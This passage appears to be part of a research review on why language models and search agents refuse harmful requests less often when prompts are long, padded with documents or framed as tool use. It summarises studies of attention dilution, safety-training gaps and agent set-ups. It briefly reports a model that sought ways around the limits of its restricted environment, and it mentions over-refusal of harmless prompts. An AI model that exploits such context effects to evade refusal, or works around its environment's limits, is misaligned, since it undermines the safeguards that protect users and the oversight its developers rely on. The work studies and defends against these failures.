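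The sharpening results also give a rough idea of how much of the damage occurs through these heads. Without repair, the six models' average F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. The best single sharpening setting raised the score at 32,768 words to 56.2, recovering 38% of the loss, while the best setting for separate pieces recovered 89%.

A chat model can't use separate pieces in the same way because it needs the documents to answer. But the software in a RAG system can identify the user's question, so a guard model can check it before the software adds the documents.

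Other researchers have tried to reduce this spreading by changing softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the same spreading of attention as the reason models fail to find the right document among a million tokens. It examines a version of softmax that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so that the advantage $d$ grows with length, as the formula requires. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Neither change has been tested for its effect on refusal.

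### From labelling text to refusing a request

Chat models show something similar when they have to find harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones, which were hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments. When harmless sentences were added and the number of harmful ones stayed the same, all three models found fewer of the harmful ones.

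The same models rarely missed harmful sentences shown one at a time. Llama-3-8B caught 89% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, but also flagged many harmless sentences. In the long lists, the models marked about the right number of sentences as harmful but often chose the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser conclude that a model can estimate how much harmful content is present without locating it. Some of the errors may instead come from difficulty keeping track of up to 200 numbers.

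A guard model can label a text safe without detecting the harmful item at all, but a chat model that gives a relevant harmful answer must have processed the request well enough to answer it. Dilution can therefore explain the loss of refusals only if it weakens the signal that triggers refusal sooner than it weakens the model's ability to identify the request. This is possible, since different attention heads may serve the two purposes, but it is an extra assumption that the explanation doesn't need for guard models.

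The request is also easier to find in a RAG prompt than in a text of unknown content, because the template and the instruction point to it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) includes a condition in which a harmful request appears word for word in a long context. On average, 100% of responses were safe without added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. A response counted as safe if it didn't fulfil the request, even if the model only said it was unable to, so refusals may have fallen further. The five-point drop in safe responses is still much smaller than the guard models' 51-point drop.

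One comparison seems to count against this explanation. Chen and colleagues gave the same texts to the general-purpose models that the six guard models were built from. Guard training had strengthened attention heads that already favoured the harmful item. At 32,768 words, the strongest heads in LlamaGuard-3 gave the item 9.4% of their attention, compared with 1.8% for the strongest heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its underlying chat model. If attention to the harmful text were all that mattered, chat models should be more vulnerable than guards. However, the inputs used the guard models' format, so Llama-3.1-8B was reading a text to classify rather than a question from a user.

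Results for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, don't follow the formula either. *When Refusals Fail* placed up to 200,000 random tokens after descriptions of harmful tasks. Dilution should lower refusals in every model, but they fell sharply in only one of the four. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, or by half according to the main text. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, and GPT-5's stayed very high. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then more as the prompt approached the model's maximum length.

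Both large changes are hard to interpret. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete harmless tasks, so the failure was not limited to refusal. The researchers suspect that many of GPT-4.1-nano's new refusals did not come from safety training. These refusals may have been closer to statements that the model could not do the task, and could therefore hide a loss of true refusals.

Tests with different types of filler don't clearly show whether dilution explains the drop in refusals. Guard models detected harmful items slightly more often, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, when the filler was on the same topic. If dilution affects chat models in the same way, unrelated text might reduce refusals slightly more. In the Ottawa test, however, responses were safest with random documents, though this could be due to answers in which the model said it was unable to help.

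### Why average attention can mislead

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that, inside chat models, relative attention to a harmful request falls as the harmless reasoning before the answer grows. Whether this drop makes a model stop refusing depends on which attention heads it affects.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, examined attention heads that support refusal in Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first. When it skips reasoning, its template contains an empty space where the reasoning would go. As the model produced the first token of its response to a harmful request, certain heads attended mostly to that empty space rather than to the request. Switching these heads off weakened the internal refusal signal more than switching off random heads did.

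A head can support refusal in this way because the template tokens come after the request and already carry information from it. The finding fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms largely at the template markers, so the last token may need little direct attention to the request, provided that an intermediate token attended to it properly.

Yan and colleagues selected heads that attended to the empty space, so other heads that support refusal may well attend directly to the request. They report how switching off the selected heads changes internal signals, but not how it changes the number of refusals in finished responses.

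Suppose that a model has 1,000 attention heads and only 50 of them affect refusal. An average over all 1,000 can hide what happens in those 50.

| | Share in the 50 heads | Share in the other 950 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, short prompt | 60% | 2% | 4.9% |
| First model, long prompt | 15% | 2% | 2.7% |
| Second model, short prompt | 60% | 5% | 7.8% |
| Second model, long prompt | 60% | 1% | 4.0% |

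Average attention to the request falls by nearly half in both models. The heads that refusal depends on lose most of their attention to the request in the first model, where refusal may well fail, and none in the second. The average alone can't distinguish these cases. If those heads attend to template tokens, even their own attention to the request is the wrong quantity to measure.

### A single paragraph and very long prompts

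Dilution is weakest as an explanation for short additions, because a single Wikipedia paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour in the Bloomberg experiment. For example, a bare prompt might have 50 tokens, 20 of them in the request, and each added paragraph might have 250.

| Score advantage | Bare request | One paragraph | Five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | 40% | 7% | 1.5% |
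| $d = 3$ | 93% | 59% | 24% |
| $d = 6$ | 99.6% | 97% | 86% |

After one paragraph is added, only heads with little or no preference for the request lose most of the attention they gave it, and those heads are unlikely to be the ones that detect harm. Dilution from one paragraph could still lead the model to answer a few borderline requests it would have refused, but it is unlikely to reduce refusals much.

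Dilution could plausibly contribute in the prompts with five paragraphs, which held about 800 words or more. Guard models lost an average of 12 points of recall between 256 and 1,024 words, and had lost 31 points by 4,096 words, or about 5,000 tokens. Beyond that length, dilution is probably the main cause of their failures. For chat models answering a direct question, it becomes a plausible main cause only at tens of thousands of tokens, and is more plausible if documents surround or follow the request. Even at that length, the small loss with word-for-word requests suggests that many models withstand dilution.

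The decisive test would be to restore attention to the request in a chat model without changing the prompt. Chen and colleagues did this only for guard models, and no one seems to have run an equivalent test of refusal. Under the formula, adding 3.5 to the score of every request token would return the request's share of attention from its level with 32,000 other tokens to its level with 1,000. As a control, researchers could apply the same boost to a harmless sentence of equal length. They could also test the change on harmless questions to see whether it makes the model decline everything.

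Refusals would need to be counted separately from replies in which the model says it is unable to answer. If restoring the request's full share of attention brought refusals back, dilution would be a cause, and sharpening attention might fix it. If the model still answered, the cause would be what it had learned to do with harmful requests in long prompts.

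## Safety training on short prompts

According to the training-distribution explanation, a model can detect a harmful request and still answer it if its developers never trained it to refuse in that kind of prompt. Researchers can test this by training a model on long prompts and checking whether it becomes safer. This training does help, but in the best available comparison, short versions of the same examples produced well over half of the improvement, so a lack of long prompts is probably not the main gap in safety training.

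### Why ability can extend further than refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called the underlying problem mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers a larger and more varied range of text than its safety training, so the model can follow instructions in many kinds of prompt in which it never learned to refuse. The paper studied deliberate attempts to defeat refusal, and later researchers extended the idea to long prompts.

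They distinguished this from competing objectives, where a model has learned both to refuse a request and to follow the instructions around it, and it follows the instructions. Task framing can work either way. An instruction to summarise may outweigh a refusal the model has learned, or it may create a kind of prompt that the model never learned to refuse.

A formula helps to show how far a lesson in refusal should carry. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ makes a refusal $r$ more likely on a harmful prompt $x$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the same refusal on another prompt $x'$ changes by

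$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x).$$

The change is large if the model's parameters affect refusal in similar ways on both prompts, and close to zero if they don't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of needless refusals, uses this kind of analysis. It explains the spread of refusal from some harmful prompts to others by the high similarity between them. Refusal also spread to harmless prompts that looked harmful, and the trained models rejected more than 20% of them.

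According to the training-distribution explanation, the change is small when $x$ is a bare question and $x'$ is a prompt full of documents. One possible reason builds on *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that safety training ties refusal to linguistic cues in the training prompts, including harmless ones. If the short, bare form of a question is one of those cues, adding documents removes part of what triggers refusal. This is an extrapolation, because the paper explains why models refuse harmless requests.

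Later training could widen the mismatch, for example when reinforcement learning rewards search agents for answering from what they retrieve.

The explanation predicts that a model will refuse less only on prompts where it can still do tasks. If a prompt is so long that the model also fails at harmless tasks, then neither its ability nor its refusal has carried over from short prompts, and a change in the refusal rate is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

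### Length, documents and tasks

A RAG prompt can differ from safety training data in its length, its documents and the task it sets. Each difference calls for different training data, though researchers often treat the three as one. If length is the problem, training on harmful requests padded with arbitrary text should be enough to fix it. If the presence of documents is the problem, adding a one-paragraph document to each example might be enough. If the task is the problem, the training set needs harmful requests to summarise, rewrite or extract, and these examples can be short.

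Adding a single paragraph had an effect in the Bloomberg experiment, so length alone is an unlikely cause, but the result can't separate the effects of the other two differences.

Two separate works named *LongSafety* provide more evidence: a benchmark by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) that compares safety with and without long contexts, and a training set by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024).

### The LongSafety benchmark

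For the benchmark, annotators searched the web for documents on topics such as fraud, self-harm and hate speech, and wrote instructions likely to draw a harmful response. This produced 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words of context. Sixteen models received each instruction alone, then before the context, then after it.

The scoring makes the drop look larger than it is. With context, a case counted as safe only if the responses in both positions were safe, whereas the instruction alone needed only one safe response. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of safe responses in the two positions, and $J$ the share of cases in which both were safe. Since $J \ge p_1 + p_2 - 1$, we can bound the average:

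$$J \;\le\; \frac{p_1+p_2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1+J}{2}.$$

The last column of the table gives this range for six of the models.

| Model | Instruction alone | Both responses safe with context | Average for a single response with context (computed range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 76.8–88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 51.6–75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 40.4–70.2% |
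| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 19.1–59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 13.4–56.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 12.3–56.2% |

For ten of the sixteen models, the whole range lies below the rate for the instruction alone, so their responses did become less safe. For the other six, including Mistral-7B, the scoring rule could in principle account for the entire drop. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell by between 17.5 and 60.8 points, which moved it from second safest of the eight open models without context to second least safe with it.

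These figures do not measure how much harmless context reduces refusals. The annotators searched for pages about dangerous subjects, and some of those pages probably contained harmful material. Some instructions also make little sense without the context. If a model is asked to summarise the methods in a text but is given no text, it can't produce much that is harmful, so the safety rate for the instruction alone would rise even if the model never refused.

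The large drop for Llama-3.1-8B contrasts with the Ottawa test, where on-topic documents left the same model about as safe as before. The type of request may again explain part of the difference, since many of the benchmark's instructions are to write, rewrite or role-play rather than to provide particular facts.

### Separating length from relevance

In a smaller experiment with four models and 400 cases, Lu and colleagues replaced the context with random words or with documents about a different safety issue, keeping the length the same. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant context. Random words and unrelated documents gave similar results, so coherence seems to matter little unless the documents are relevant.

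The documents' relevance made a large difference to the GPT-4o models but a fairly small one to the Llama-3.1 models. Since Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate fell so far on the full benchmark, random words of the same length probably caused much of the same drop.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the context. They took 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of context, split each context into 100-word paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini rank the paragraphs by relevance. They then built contexts of different lengths from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that.

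Both experiments suggest that length matters most for the Llama-3.1 models and relevant content for the GPT-4o models. A lack of long prompts in safety training could explain the Llama result, but dilution could explain it equally well. Neither explains the GPT-4o result, because 500 words is a short prompt and adding thousands more made little difference. That result is easier to explain if the GPT-4o models lacked safety training with relevant documents or document tasks.

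Safety also varied with the task. Averaged over the sixteen models, 46.3% of question-answering cases were safe with context, compared with less than 30% for generating text, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting. We would expect this if safety training consisted mostly of questions. However, each task used different requests, and some may have been harder to refuse. A cleaner test would present the same harmful request as a question, a summarising task and a rewriting task.

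### Training models on long harmful prompts

Huang and colleagues built a training set of about 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens. Each example has a long context, a query and a safe response. In five of the eight tasks, only the query is harmful, which is close to the case where harmless documents are added to a harmful request. In the other three, some or all of the context is harmful.

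The researchers trained six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. The four options were typically a response that misunderstands the task, one that fails to find the information, one that recognises the risk but is still unsafe, and one that is safe. The score is based on how often the model chose the safe response.

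All six models improved by 3.4 to 15.1 points. On the questions with harmless contexts, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.5 to 62.2, and the other five gained 4.4 to 11.0 points. A multiple-choice score measures whether a model picks the safe response, which is easier than writing one, so these gains don't show that the training restored refusals. Huang and colleagues do describe one written example, in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave hacking techniques before the training and declined afterwards.

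To test whether short data would do the same, they made a second version of the training set with the same queries and responses but no long contexts. They also tried two existing short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. In this comparison, they mixed every safety set in equal parts with LongAlign, a collection of ordinary long-context tasks, so that training always included long text.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
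|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF and LongAlign | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails and LongAlign | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety without contexts, and LongAlign | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety with contexts, and LongAlign | 54.5 | 63.7 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, the choice of queries and responses mattered more than whether a long context came with them. The version of their data without contexts produced 64% of the full gain for Llama-3.1-8B and 62% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the two existing collections of short safety data produced far less. Their conclusion that short safety data and general long-context training cannot replace safety training on long prompts is stronger than these figures support.

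The long contexts added another 4.1 points for one model and 4.6 for the other. With about 1,000 questions and one training run per condition, these differences are only about twice the sampling error. Both models improved, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Huang and colleagues did not report a model trained on LongAlign alone, so some of the gain in every trained model may come from practice with long text rather than from safety data.

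### Why a successful repair is only partial evidence

Training on long harmful prompts would help under all four explanations, so its success would show that the model can learn to be safe in long prompts, but not why it was unsafe before. If dilution weakens the signal for refusal, training could strengthen attention to the request or make the model refuse on a weaker signal. If the opening tokens of the response decide the outcome, training could make the model more likely to open with a refusal after a long prompt. If a document task keeps refusal from being triggered, examples of such tasks could teach the model to refuse in them.

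Huang and colleagues report that training on long examples brought much broader gains than we would expect if the problem were a lack of such examples. In that case, the training should help mainly with long prompts, and most of all with the kinds of task in the training set.

On SALAD-Bench, a safety test with short adversarial prompts, the full training set raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5.9 to 33.7, while the version without contexts raised it only to 13.8. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.3 to 35.7 with the full set and to 14.7 without contexts. Long examples thus improved safety on short prompts more than short examples did. On the long-context test, all six models gained more on task types absent from the training set than on those in it. These gains look at least partly like a general increase in caution.

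Researchers could test this explanation more precisely by training four copies of a model on the same harmful requests and refusals, with the same number of examples, and varying only how the requests are presented. One copy would be trained on the bare requests, one on requests padded with unrelated text, one on requests with a short relevant document, and one on requests phrased as summarising or rewriting tasks. Researchers could then test each copy on long prompts with documents to see which change restores refusal. Measuring attention to the request before and after training would help distinguish this explanation from dilution. Guard models would be a natural place to start, because dilution is best documented in them and Chen and colleagues considered only repairs without retraining.

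### When more padding leads to more refusals

The simplest form of the training-distribution explanation predicts that refusals become steadily rarer as a prompt grows longer than those in safety training. The refusal rates in *When Refusals Fail*, the December 2025 study that padded agents' prompts with random tokens, don't follow this pattern. The researchers used the easiest versions of 44 harmful tasks, which included hints and step-by-step instructions.

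| Model | Refusal rate without padding | Change as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Rose to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, then lower at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | Fell to about 10% (abstract) or by half (main text) at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between 10% and 20% in most categories | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's maximum length |
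| GPT-5 | Very high | No fall at up to 150,000 tokens |

GPT-4.1-nano is the clearest exception, but its refusal rate rose most at prompt lengths where the explanation makes no firm prediction. At 200,000 tokens, its score on harmless tasks had dropped from 80% to 40%, so its general ability had not carried over to long prompts either. Prompts of up to 50,000 tokens are more informative, because the models could still do most of the harmless tasks. In that range, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate was already falling, while the rates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little. Of the four models, only Grok 4 Fast gives the explanation much support.

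As the padding grew, a larger share of Grok 4 Fast's refusals also came after it had started using tools, although these late refusals remained uncommon. The model may have taken longer to recognise the task's purpose, or may have recognised it at the start without refusing.

The researchers also varied the type and position of the padding, but reported the results as a harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most with passages of fiction, followed by Wikipedia text related to the task, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast's scores had no clear order by padding type. Both models kept more of their performance when the padding came before the task than after it. The harm score drops both when an agent refuses and when it fails, so these results can't show whether refusal depends on the type or position of the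 padding.

Harmless text before a request can also make a model decline more often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that all nine models tested complied less often with requests for a critical opinion after answering a harmless factual question.

### Explicit requests in long prompts

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* includes a better test of length, with fifteen more recent models and padding from ordinary books. A single model accounted for more than half of the small average drop in safe responses to word-for-word requests.

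| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all fifteen | 100% | 96% | 95% |

Without Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%. So for most of these models, length alone did little to make responses to an explicit request harmful. Refusal rates may have fallen further, because even a partial answer counted as safe.

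The book text was unrelated to the requests, so the test doesn't show whether relevant documents would have a larger effect. The training-distribution explanation could still be right, because models would be expected to show this resilience if developers have added long prompts to their safety training since 2024. Gemini 3 Flash may have had less of that training than the other models, or may differ from them in some other way.

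### What developers disclose about long prompts

OpenAI has nearly endorsed this explanation in the case of long conversations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. But a long conversation differs from a prompt full of documents because it includes the model's own earlier responses, and the user's situation may change during it.

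OpenAI later reported that safe responses in such conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It measured this on long test conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The company wanted the model to recognise when something said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. With benign context, the harmful request is explicit and the earlier text is harmless, so improvement in one setting may not carry over to the other.

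In July 2026, OpenAI described another problem, with a model that works on long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways around them. This persistence has little to do with whether a model refuses a question that comes with documents.

OpenAI does not say in these statements how long its safety training prompts were or how many of them included documents. Without those figures, outside researchers can't tell whether a model that keeps refusing in long prompts learned to do so from long examples or generalized from short ones.

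## Search agents and the instruction to retrieve and answer

A search agent is a language model that can write its own search queries, read the results and then answer. Its prompt contains both instructions for using the search tool and the documents it finds, and either may cause it to stop refusing. Yu and colleagues found that five models refused fewer harmful requests as search agents than alone, but they introduced the instructions and the documents together. Later experiments that partly separate the two suggest that an agent-style prompt has little effect by itself, while visible tools and supplied documents can each have a large effect.

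### Five models with and without search

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful requests without search tools, as an agent with access to Wikipedia, and as two web agents, one built with the Agno software framework and the other with AutoGen. The agents decided whether to search. They also tested versions of the open models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction.

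The table gives refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals, on the 200 harmful prompts of a test called XSTest.

| Model | Alone | Refusal direction removed | Wikipedia agent | Web agent (Agno) | Web agent (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% ± 3 | 6% ± 4 | 68% ± 9 | 55% ± 9 | 82% ± 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% ± 2 | 79% ± 6 | 86% ± 5 | 88% ± 5 | 88% ± 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% ± 2 | 75% ± 8 | 79% ± 7 | 78% ± 8 | 83% ± 7 |
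| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% ± 4 | 47% ± 11 | 81% ± 8 | 79% ± 9 | 78% ± 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% ± 3 | – | 85% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 | 85% ± 6 |

Refusal rates fell more on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks written for web agents. The five models refused an average of 84% of these requests when alone, and between 60% and 63% as agents.

Qwen's two web agents used the same search engine, yet one refused 55% of the XSTest prompts and the other 82%. The difference probably comes from how each framework instructs the model or presents the pages. The other four models show no such gap, so this is only weak evidence that the framework matters.

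For some models, the version with the refusal direction removed is a poor baseline. Llama's version still declined 79% of the prompts, which suggests that either the removal was incomplete or the judge, a language model, counted other safe responses as refusals. The judge's scoring guide also had no separate category for answers in which a model said it was unable to answer, so the true drop in refusals may be larger than the table shows.

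Refusal rates fell less in larger models when the team ran Gemma 3 as a Wikipedia agent in four sizes. On XSTest, the rate fell by 31 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 6 points at 27 billion, though the 27-billion model still lost 21 points on SafeArena. The drop can be larger in commercial systems. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of hazardous scientific requests, OpenAI's o3 rejected 82.2% of requests alone and 45.0% as o3 Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. Differences in training between the two systems may also contribute to that gap.

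### One document, ten documents and better search

Yu and colleagues built three Wikipedia agents from Llama-3.2-3B to test whether the amount or the accuracy of the retrieved text mattered. The first agent retrieved one document with one query. The second searched over four rounds and retrieved ten documents each time. The third did the same, but with queries that software had optimised.

Most of the fall in refusals came with the single document. Ten documents over four rounds lowered the rate only slightly further. Similarly, one paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour in plain RAG. Better search did not make the agent less safe. The optimised agent found 49.7% of the relevant documents in its top five results, compared with 16.8% for the agent with ordinary queries, and often scored slightly better on safety.

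The recall figures come from HoVer, a collection of factual claims to check, so they don't measure how relevant the documents were to the harmful requests. The agent that retrieved one document had better recall (26.7%) than the unoptimised one that retrieved ten. Going from one document to ten therefore meant more text but less accurate search, and the lower relevance of the extra text could have offset any harm from it. The optimised agent makes this less likely, since it had both more text and better recall and was still no worse.

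These results count against dilution as the main cause, because dilution should have kept lowering the refusal rate as the text grew. However, as in plain RAG, the first document was added together with new instructions.

Another comparison is weak evidence that the instructions, or at least the set-up, matter. Llama-3.2-3B also ran as an agent in a third framework, DSPy, which searched Wikipedia by similarity of meaning. There it refused 68% of the XSTest prompts and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 86% and 65% in the main Wikipedia agent. The two agents used the same model and encyclopaedia but differed in both search method and framework.

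### What safety prompts restore

Yu and colleagues also added safety instructions to each agent. The agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query, and to check its response before giving it.

The safety prompts restored about 44% of the lost refusals, averaged over the five models, three agents and two harm tests. Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 68% to 84% as a Wikipedia agent and from 55% to 77% as an Agno web agent. Llama's AutoGen agent returned to 82% on SafeArena, the same rate as the model alone. The rate was lower with the safety prompt in 6 of the 30 combinations, usually by a point or two. The largest drop was from 85% to 76%, for GPT-4o-mini as a Wikipedia agent on XSTest.

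Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a similarly partial effect at an earlier step, when the model decides whether to fetch a web page for a harmful request. Adding a safety warning, a more restrictive description of the tool, or both lowered the fetch rate by an average of 14.2 points in six open models. With both, the models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

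We would expect partial recovery if instructions to answer compete with instructions to be safe. But a reminder about safety could also make up for a refusal signal that long text had weakened, so the recovery is poor evidence for any one explanation.

The same problem affects a remedy for models that handle images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that repeating the original request and image just before the final response partly restored refusal. The proposed causes of the lost refusals were that tool results make the harmful request less prominent and that the model turns to reporting what the tools found. Repeating the request could counter either one, so the improvement doesn't show which was responsible.

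### The agent prompt without documents

Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why search agents refuse less. Retrieved text may change the model's role, so that it synthesises information instead of judging whether a request is safe. Or the agent's instructions to retrieve and answer may override its safety instructions. Under both hypotheses, the model refuses less because of how its task is framed, by the documents in the first and by the prompt in the second.

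Let $R(p,d)$ be the refusal rate, where $p$ is 1 if the model has the agent prompt and $d$ is 1 if it has documents. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$R(0,0)-R(1,1) = \big[R(0,0)-R(1,0)\big] + \big[R(1,0)-R(1,1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the agent prompt, and the second is the effect of adding documents once that prompt is in place. The experiment measures only their sum. For example, with refusal rates of 96% for Qwen alone and 68% for Qwen as a Wikipedia agent, the documents caused the whole drop if $R(1,0)$ is 96%, and the prompt caused it if $R(1,0)$ is 68%.

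The missing control is therefore $R(1,0)$, the agent prompt with no documents. A researcher could keep the instructions and the search tool but have every search return an empty page. The instructions would also have to let the model answer from its own knowledge, so that it doesn't say it is unable to answer because the searches found nothing.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) come closest to this control in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a safety test for agents, and changed the prompt in steps. The agent prompt encouraged tool use, although no tools were available at first. They then made tools visible but told the model to reply in ordinary prose, and finally told it to carry out the task with a tool. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

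| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Across all eight models, the agent prompt alone changed the refusal rate by between −2.4 and +8.2 points. Compared with conversation, the rate was 6.4 to 38.9 points lower when the tools were visible and 15.5 to 84.4 points lower when the model was told to use one. An agent can therefore refuse much less often even if it hasn't read any documents.

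This counts against the idea that describing the model as an agent is enough to override its safety training. But an instruction may still matter once the model can act on it. The training-distribution explanation is also consistent with this result, because a prompt that lists tools looks different from a question on its own.

The tasks called for actions rather than answers from documents, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to search. The scoring also changed between conditions. A guard model judged the responses when no tools were visible, and software checked for harmful tool calls when tools were visible. If the software counted every response without a harmful tool call as a refusal, it would have missed harmful advice in prose, and the true losses would be larger.

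*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found little effect from an agent-style set-up. Models responded safely 75.9% of the time when they received requests directly and 75.1% of the time under ReAct, a common pattern in which a model alternates reasoning with actions. These rates combine four tests, including one of flattery, so refusal could have changed even though the combined rate barely did.

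### When the agent chooses whether to search

Another way to separate the effect of documents from the effect of instructions is to compare agents that may search with systems that always receive documents. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with prompts closely matched in wording. All the prompts told the model to support any user instruction, which may have raised the unsafe response rate in every condition. The table gives the rates on StrongReject.

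| Model | Alone | Documents always added | Agent with optional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

With the agent prompt, which told it to search when needed, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as safe as it was alone. It was about twice as likely to respond harmfully when documents always came with the request. The supplied documents also did more harm than the agent prompt in the two smaller Qwen models, but the Mistral agent was about as unsafe as the Mistral version that always had documents.

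When the agents chose not to search, they also gave fewer harmful responses. The lower rate may reflect the requests rather than the absence of documents, because a model inclined to refuse a request has no reason to search for it. These cases therefore don't reliably measure the effect of the agent prompt without documents.

A model decides whether to search before it has read any retrieved documents, so those documents cannot have caused the decision, whether by dilution or by changing the model's role. Nawal and colleagues gave seven open models the address of a web page along with either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summary requests. For the harmful requests, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and five of the seven models fetched the page more than 60% of the time.

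The share of requests that lead to a search is an unreliable measure of refusal, though. In 33.6% of the harmful cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. And Mistral-7B, which seldom fetched anything, gave harmful responses to 64.5% of the requests where it did not use the tool.

Nawal and colleagues also rewrote parts of 147 harmful requests. Replacing the phrase that named the harmful action changed how often the models fetched the page by an average of 19 points. Replacing the topic changed it by 8 points, and replacing wording that asked for detail changed it by 7. The models evidently respond to what the user wants done as well as the subject. But replacing the harmful action usually makes a request harmless, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the task changes and the harm stays the same.

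### Training an agent to search safely

Zhan and colleagues then trained search agents with reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers to factual questions raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent's unsafe response rate on StrongReject from 27.3% to 36.3%. But with a different training algorithm, GRPO, the same kind of reward lowered the rate to 20.0%.

Their SafeSearch method mixed the factual questions with about 12,000 harmful prompts and gave those prompts a different reward. Leaving out a small penalty for badly formatted responses, the reward for a response $y$ after $n$ searches was

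$$r = 0.5\Big[s(y) + 0.01\sum_{t=1}^{n} 0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t)\Big].$$

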